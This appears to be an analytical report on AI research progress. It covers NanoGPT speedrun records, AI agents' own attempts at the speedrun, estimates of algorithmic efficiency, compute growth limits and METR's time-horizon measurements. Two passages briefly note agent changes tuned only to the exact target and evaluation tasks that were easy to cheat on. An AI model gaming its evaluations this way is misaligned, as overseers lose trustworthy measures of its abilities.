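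That share clearly changed at the break. METR estimates that contributors had spent about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000, by April 2026, and that only about $50,000 of this went into the first 19 records. Each 1% gain cost around $200 before the break. From the middle of the stretch before the break to the middle of the stretch after it, speed rose nearly sixfold and the cost of a 1% gain rose more than twelvefold. Fitting one exponent across the break would give a β of about 1.4.

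But much of the early work had been done elsewhere, and the contest's accounts leave out the years that other researchers spent developing the techniques contributors imported. By the language model's estimates, an imported change takes about two hours per 1% improvement and an invented one about eight times as long, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the two stretches. The later stretch is the better guide to how hard it is to find new improvements. A company that can draw on a large stock of published research might make easy progress for much longer than these contributors did.

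The two contributors said that their tools and intuition improved with practice but the remaining ideas became harder to find. Neither felt that records were taking less time overall. METR finds the stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

### Two records that broke the pattern

The next records did break with the earlier pattern, but in the opposite direction from the one METR had in mind. Record 92 cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds with many changes, including a shallower model, less precise arithmetic and an 84.6-million-row table of short token sequences. Comparing it with earlier records that made only one or two changes exaggerates the jump.

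Brunborg then reached 6.7 seconds, mainly by adding a lookup table that records which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. He built it on the machine's CPUs, which until then had been mostly idle while the GPUs did the training. As the language model processes a text, it receives the most common continuations from the table as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

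The hints are most impressive on rare passages, which small models can hardly learn. The test text includes lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model's loss on such passages is 3.4 to 4.6, so it gives the right token a probability of roughly 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, a probability of 83% to 97%. But Brunborg attributes most of the gain to ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

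At the average rate of records 20 to 91, cutting the time from 67.6 seconds to 6.7 would have taken about 160 more records. At METR's estimate of 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, Brunborg's change alone would equal about 2,900 hours, more than METR's estimate for the whole contest up to April 2026. So a β near 0 would have given a bad forecast, even though it fitted the one doubling of speed that METR had measured.

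One could dispute whether this is the same kind of progress, since most earlier records made a model learn faster, while this one lets it rely on a stored table. The gain may not carry over to large models. Some earlier records used related ideas. Record 62 gave the model information about pairs of tokens, and record 92 used a large table of longer sequences. Brunborg's hints take this approach further. If these records did build on one another, they resemble the recombination models of search, in which one invention makes others possible.

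The jump also shows how hard it is to estimate a lower limit for the record times. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, closing 18% of the gap to the hardware limit. Taken literally, those figures put the limit at about 67.5 seconds. Record 91 was almost exactly that time, and the next two records were far below it. Such a limit holds only for a given amount of computation, and contributors keep finding ways to reduce the amount needed.

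### Agents on the same script

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce improvements that people had made. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent receives the script of one record and has to reproduce the next, with or without hints. Agents have since contributed improvements of their own. In the official history up to April 2026, METR found four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person. These records cut the time by an average of 1.0%, slightly less than the typical record of that period.

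One of the four agents, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had overlooked for months. Another, Aster, improved the low-level code that runs on the graphics chips. *Aster* (2026) reports a gain of 1.6%, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. By the time the change entered the official record, other contributors had already brought the time down to 92.1 seconds, and it saved only 0.5% more, presumably because some of the gains overlapped. METR rates all four agents' contributions as shallow to moderate, but notes that a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. METR doesn't know how many failed attempts preceded these contributions or how much guidance people gave the agents.

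To see how progress depends on spending, METR ran six agents, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips, up to five days and up to $10,000, most of which was spent on experiments. Because training times and losses vary by chance, METR then reran every promising script more than 40 times. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had seemed to make progress, but the reruns showed no gain from either. The best results were gains of about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% from GPT-5.5.

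METR summarises each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. With human work at $2,500 per 1%, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The figures depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
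| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data and Opus 4.8's rearranged schedule, which saved about 60 training steps. He rejected changes that would work only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before the end. He described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

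These results partly fit the apple-picking model. Agents made their cheapest gains early and then fell behind the human line, as the model predicts for searchers with limited reach. But each doubling of the budget kept adding a roughly similar amount to the newer AI models' gains, while in the apple-picking model, an agent that has picked its low apples gains almost nothing from another doubling. The curves look more like random draws from a distribution with an exponential tail, but the two patterns are hard to distinguish over budgets of a few thousand dollars.

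Newer models have done much better on a related task. The speedrun's optimiser track counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change only the optimiser and a few related settings. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company ran 18 models on it in 153 attempts, with eight H200 chips each and no internet access. They started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human submission needed 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results, of which these are a selection:

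| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so, so its progress slowed sharply but didn't stop. Its final script needed 17% fewer steps than the one it started with. Opus 4.8 cut steps by 8%, compared with a 1.5% improvement in METR's run. The two tasks use different measures, but the starting points probably explain much of the difference. METR's agents began near the best human-written script, while Prime Intellect's began well behind it, with many easy improvements still to make. The results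 also come from each model's best run, and two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day.

The strongest agents stood out by repeating borderline tests and returning to ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that is useless in one script may help in another. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one such late retest saved 31 steps. Parts that have to change together slow down a search that tests one part at a time.

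An earlier experiment suggests that how far agents get also depends on what people discover, an effect the apple-picking model leaves out. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 H200 hours. Opus reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990 at the time, with the help of Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

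Three months later, none of the 153 runs had produced a fundamentally new method either. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or the contest's narrow rules. In METR's terms, the agents were importing and adapting, the kind of work that had made the first 19 records so easy for people. By August 2026, though, the best agents could recover most of the human progress on the optimiser track in under nine days without looking anything up.

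## Training efficiency of language models, 2012 to 2026

The speedrun measures how long one small model takes to reach a fixed target. AI companies train larger models every year and publish little about how they do it, so outsiders can't time them this way. Researchers instead estimate how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) a newer method needs to match an older model. A method that needs a third as much has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The standard estimate for language models is that the compute needed to match a given model halves about every eight months, and many AI forecasts assume this will continue.

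### A 44-fold gain in recognising images

In the first well-known estimate, which was for image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*) measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. To match it, a design had to include the correct label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training consists of repeated passes through the photographs, so a design can save compute by needing fewer passes or fewer operations per pass.

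| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A 44-fold gain in seven years means efficiency doubled every 16 months on average. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain. Going by the years in the table, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year up to 2014, 1.7-fold a year from 2014 to 2017, and 1.4-fold a year after that. This looks like a slowdown, but six networks are too few to establish one.

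The total gain also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Research effort was also growing. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, so even steady progress would not have meant steady research productivity.

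### An exponential by assumption

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published test results instead of retraining old models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation to them. It describes a model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, which falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D rise:

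loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

E is the lowest loss possible on the text, and a, b, p and q are constants. (Ho and colleagues mostly left E out, because their data couldn't pin it down.) To represent better methods, they let each parameter and each token count for more as time passes, so that after t years

effective N = N · e^(ut) and effective D = D · e^(vt)

Training takes about 6 · N · D operations, so better methods make effective compute grow at the rate u + v. In the best fit, this sum was about 1 per year, so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year and the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months).

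Because u and v are constants, the equation assumes exponential progress, so fitting it to the data measures the rate of progress but doesn't test whether progress was exponential. Ho and colleagues therefore tried a version with one rate before a cutoff year and another after it, for several cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after the cutoff every time, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warn that the test has too little statistical power to detect weaker changes. Versions in which the exponents p and q change over time predicted the results about as well. The analysis could easily have missed a moderate slowdown.

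Extending the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. The data don't directly show a gain that large, or even a 10,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues saw this as a reason for caution and suggested that some inventions might bring large gains only in large models.

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. That is clearly wrong, as Anson Ho, the study's lead author, acknowledges in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and found that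 some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

### Gains that don't multiply

A 22,000-fold gain should have left traces in the form of specific inventions. To find them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran ablations: they took one component at a time out of a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested these components:

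- the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input
- the positional encoding, which tells the model where each token stands in the text
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage of training
- the optimiser

Each of these made training less than twice as efficient, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The researchers also tested the switch from the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, to the Transformer that language models use today. If the separate gains multiplied together, a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient.

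On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the predicted gain. If the same ratio held for ten improvements of 20% each, together they would give a 3.4-fold gain instead of a 6.2-fold one. Byrnes (2026) suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is because old and new models each combine parts that work well together. Removing one part leaves the rest badly matched, so the part seems to contribute more than it does.

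Other studies give rough estimates of the gains from better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. Including these brings the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small to explain the 22,000.

### An advantage that grows with compute

These ablations used models that took about 10^15 operations to train, while a large training run in 2023 took about ten million times as many. Gundlach and colleagues therefore asked whether some inventions bring larger gains at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million, and fitted a power law to the excess loss, the part of the loss above the lowest value possible on the text. With C for training compute, the fits are:

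- LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Transformer with the components of 2017: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
- modern Transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

Ten times as much compute cuts the excess loss by 14% in an LSTM and by about 19% in either Transformer. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements made after 2017 help by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. To find out by how much, one sets the LSTM's loss equal to that of the 2017 Transformer and solves for the compute that the LSTM would need. Divided by the Transformer's own compute, this gives a gain of roughly 0.000077 · C^0.33:

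| Compute of the Transformer | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 63 |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain by about 4.5, so the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one more, which concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into size, so that parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow about equally. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the Chinchilla rule brings almost no gain at 10^19 operations, a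 3.4-fold gain at 10^22 and would bring a gain of about 18-fold at 10^24. Byrnes thinks that this is partly why nobody noticed the mistake for two years. It wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it took many large runs.

At the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the reconstructed gains since 2012 are as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
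|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from a decade of Moore's law.

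The true share of scale-dependent changes may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found a much higher gain that keeps rising with compute. One put it at 7 for 10^22 operations, and the other at 20 for 10^20. Optimisers seemed to help equally at every scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes new ones whose advantage grows with scale, reaching a gain of about 1.4.

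### How one invention can look like years of progress

Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017 and never improves its methods again. It trains its 2017 model with 10^18 operations and then uses four times as much compute each year. The fitted curves give:

| Year | Compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 63 | 1 |
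| 2020 | 6.4 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 245 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 960 | 1 |

The company's methods become 58% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, doubling about every 18 months, although it has invented nothing since 2017. The gain is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.33, so when compute grows exponentially at the rate g, the gain grows exponentially at 0.33 · g. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure, 63% a year, for modern mixture-of-experts models that follow the historical growth of compute. The same models show a constant twofold gain when measured against ordinary modern Transformers.

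Measured efficiency can grow at a steady exponential rate without a steady supply of new ideas, because the rate can depend on how fast companies buy chips. In the search models, a constant rate of progress depended instead on how many good ideas remained and how many people were looking for them.

One reader of Byrnes's post doubted that this problem affects the eight-month estimate. After 2018, the data include models of many sizes from each year, so a statistical fit could in principle separate the effect of date from that of compute. If newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. The objection is reasonable, but models trained with more compute also tended to be newer, and the reader concedes that this correlation makes the results very noisy.

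### Extrapolating across five orders of magnitude

The reconstruction's weakness is that nobody trained a large LSTM to check it. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, but the conclusions concern models trained with 10^22. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho calls extending the curves across five orders of magnitude "heroically extrapolating" and points out that scale-dependence might change with scale.

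Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain when extrapolated this far. The exponents of the LSTM and the modern Transformer differ by 0.026. If the losses at 10^16 operations stayed as measured, the total gain in 2023 would be 485 instead of 3,360 if that difference were a quarter smaller, and 35,860 if it were a quarter larger. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

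The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings at larger sizes might have narrowed the gap. Within the range the experiments covered, however, the modern Transformer's measured gain rose from 7.9 at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29 at an excess loss of 2.5. This is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the figure of 3,360 is only a rough estimate.

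### From 30% a year to 60-fold

Estimates of the current rate of progress differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year. He said companies regularly found gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. He thought the pace had probably risen since 2020, when his team had estimated 1.68-fold a year, equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's doubling every 16 months.

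Ho's best guess is now that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate covers all of training, including post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

The highest estimate comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation focused on the risks of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them to measure how fast the compute requirement fell. A weighted average of the slopes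 gives a 60-fold gain per year, while the median gives 16-fold. He expected a gain of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Such trend lines are often fitted to only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho notes that a fivefold gain per month, taken literally, would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

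Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, thinks the high estimates mix several kinds of progress. He estimates that changes to the core learning method, such as the network's design and the optimiser, brought a gain of less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year, excluding the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. He first guessed three- to fivefold, but raised the figure after readers pointed to inventions he had left out. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, though their study deliberately stops in 2023.

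Byrnes treats system optimisations, which make a given computation run faster on a given machine, as a separate category. They can speed up a careless first version perhaps 20-fold, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot work more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Large training runs appear to have made little progress in using their chips more fully, according to figures from the reader who listed the untested techniques. They used about 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and around 40% in several runs of 2024 and 2025, with one reaching 55%.

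Engineers still work hard to use chips efficiently, because this is harder in larger clusters. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because of communication delays. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as efficient. But anyone who also counts all the new chips as growth in compute counts this improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes a lot of this double counting.

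Byrnes also argues that fourfold a year would imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he finds incredible. But Amodei gave fourfold as the rate in 2025. If the rate had risen smoothly from 1.68-fold to fourfold over those seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold. That is still far more than Byrnes's figure of tenfold, so the two must be counting different things, or one of them is badly wrong.

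| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | core learning methods, 2018 to early 2026 | 1.3 |
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | known inventions at the compute of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Amodei | new methods and more efficient use of hardware, 2025 | 4 |
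| Ho in 2026 | all of training, including data and post-training | 10 |
| Scher | matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

### Better data or better methods

Some of the disagreement is about whether to count better training data. Byrnes cites nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 in early 2026, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests dividing this reduction into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from system optimisations and 8 from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational material. Apart from the hardware factor, these are guesses, but they show how training costs can fall quickly while core methods improve slowly.

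Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. He describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up model size and data. By 2025 he saw signs that new methods, including the Muon optimiser from the speedrun, were contributing more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published method for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of method and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 operations, better data brought a gain of 12.0 over the six years and better methods brought 3.7.

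Multiplied together, these would give a 44-fold gain. But Patel and Han also report that moving from the 2019 method and data to those of 2025 raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold in six years. As in the ablations, the combined gain is well below the product. The total leaves out longer context windows, better tokenisers and the use of AI-written text.

Gains from better training data may shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models can learn from good and mediocre text alike. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are also selections from the same stock of web pages, which limits the gains from better selection.

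Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, also makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which makes the method look extremely efficient. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it doesn't give developers a more capable model without a better teacher. It probably raises Scher's estimate, which measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. Ho notes that some studies found very high rates of improvement even after trying to exclude distilled models, so distillation can't explain all the high estimates.

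Byrnes and Ho disagree about what better data can explain. Ho thinks data and scale-dependence both matter, but isn't sure either alone can fully account for the numbers. Byrnes replies that the eight-month estimate used loss on fixed texts, which better training data improves only slightly, so he relies on scale-dependence to explain it. Data matter more in the benchmark-based estimates. A reader of his post points out that the categories also overlap, because developers need better algorithms to produce good synthetic data.

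### Prices for running a model

A 2025 study by Gundlach and others estimated that, among open models and after adjusting for cheaper hardware, better methods make running a model of a given quality about three times as efficient each year. That is close to the estimates for training, and people sometimes cite falling prices for using AI models as further evidence of better training methods. Byrnes argues that the cause is different, because as the largest models improve, developers can distil them into better small models, which cost much less to run.

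One reader objected that distillation should lower the price only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered with a hypothetical case in which one developer distils an older model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a newer, better model into 40 billion. The two small models might perform equally well, but the second is much cheaper to run. So prices can keep falling as long as the largest models keep improving, even if distillation itself does not.

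### If compute stopped growing

Forethought used an earlier version of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate how much efficiency would have improved with less compute. With the compute actually used, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen by a factor of 155, doubling every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of that smaller gain came from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

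Two other calculations give similar rates. The 2.7-fold annual gain of Ho and colleagues includes a factor of 1.6 from using the Transformer at ever larger scales, and dividing that out leaves 1.7-fold. Patel and Han, who kept compute fixed, measured 1.57-fold. These figures cover different periods and kinds of progress, so their agreement is partly luck. Still, they suggest that if compute stopped growing, the measured gain in pretraining efficiency would fall from nearly threefold a year to between 1.5-fold and twofold. If growth in compute only slowed, the fall would be smaller.

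Progress in the best models would probably slow more than that, because they would also lose the direct benefit of extra compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements in methods and data brought a gain of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Over the period they studied, the training compute of the top-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold, and compute accounts for 80–90% of those models' performance.

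New inventions might also become rarer if research budgets stop growing, because an improvement that helps more at larger scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, and researchers might never see its advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. For a given T, capability rises in proportion to A until A reaches T, after which better methods add nothing until companies add compute.

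But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody had much reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed compute budget, and that researchers might find them if budgets stopped growing. Academic laboratories already do some work of this kind. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data. A central question in the debate about AI systems that speed up their own development is how far such progress could go without more compute.

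The mechanical part of the slowdown would begin as soon as compute stopped growing, before researchers had time to run out of ideas. For the company that invented nothing after 2017, the measured gain would fall from 58% a year to zero if analysts compared its models with LSTMs. If they used the 2017 Transformer as the baseline instead, the measured gain would be zero throughout.

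## Training compute and the length of tasks AI completes

AI companies have made their training methods more efficient and have trained with much more compute each year. Returns appear to shrink when measured by a language model's prediction error, which falls only slowly as compute increases. But the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, and at a faster rate since 2024.

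### What ten times as much compute buys

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as developers train it with more compute. In the form given by Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, it reads:

loss = E + K · C^(−κ)

C is compute, E is again the lowest loss possible on the text, and K and κ are constants. The power law applies only to the loss above E. Lu defines C as the arithmetic that a plain version of the model would need, with every part of the network working on every token at the same numerical precision. Lu counts shortcuts such as mixture-of-experts models as efficiency gains instead.

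Lu sets the exponent κ to 0.063 as an illustration, without fitting it to data. At that value, ten times as much compute cuts the excess loss by 13.5% (10^(−0.063) ≈ 0.865). Halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute (2^(1/0.063)).

| Compute | Excess loss left | Cut since the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 10 | 86.5% | 13.5 |
| 100 | 74.8% | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 64.7% | 10.1 |
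| 10,000 | 56.0% | 8.7 |
| 100,000 | 48.4% | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 41.9% | 6.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining excess loss but requires ten times as much additional compute as the previous one. The results also depend heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a modern Transformer, halving the excess loss would take only about 1,700 times as much compute.

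Lu also calculates how much the excess loss would fall over ten years if a developer used the same amount of energy on training every year and the compute accumulated. It would fall by 14% if efficiency never improved, by 25% if efficiency doubled every two years, and by 31% if it doubled every 16 months. Developers who want faster progress have to use more energy each year.

### How long compute can keep growing

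*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the training compute of leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the excess loss in Lu's illustration would fall by 9% a year and halve in a little over seven years. Growth may have been less regular recently, as Ho saw little of it in the year before February 2026.

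Chips are improving much more slowly than that. Their performance per dollar has recently grown by about 49% a year, and the energy efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers by about 34%. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest training run would triple every year and its energy use would grow 3.4-fold. Within five years, a $100 million run would become a $25 billion run, and the cluster's power draw would rise from 20 megawatts to 8,500, the output of eight or nine large nuclear reactors.

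The supply of chips sets another limit, because frontier training can outgrow it only for a while. The world's raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If capacity kept growing at that rate while frontier training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, a run's share of capacity would rise from 2% to nearly all of it in seven years.

Other proposed limits are time and money. Edelman and Ho, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, argue that compute growth will slow because of increasing lead times. OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, imply that the company's compute will keep growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

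### How METR measures the length of tasks

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates an AI's time horizon:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure.
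2. Each AI attempts the same tasks several times without help, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. How long the AI takes doesn't matter.
3. For each AI, METR fits a curve to the results. The logarithm of the odds of success is a − b · log₂(t), where t is the human time and a and b are constants.
4. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, which is 2^(a/b).

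Suppose an AI has a 50% time horizon of one hour and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

An AI with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks overall, but it can do some of them almost every time and others almost never. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at the same task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% that Nguyen and Fithian would expect if the attempts were independent.

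### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At these rates, the time horizon would grow 3.3-fold and tenfold a year, respectively. Progress did speed up, but the two figures also cover different years and tasks.

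METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, allows a comparison of the old tasks with a revised set:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 old tasks | Doubling time, 228 revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the top row uses those models' old results in both columns. The doubling time depends more on the choice of years than on the choice of tasks. November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR measured in January for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence that progress sped up further during 2026.

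The revision still changed the results noticeably. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old ones were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. On the revised tasks, the time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5, released 21 months later, rose from 138 minutes to 214. The revision alone shortened the doubling time measured between these two models from 5.2 months to 3.6.

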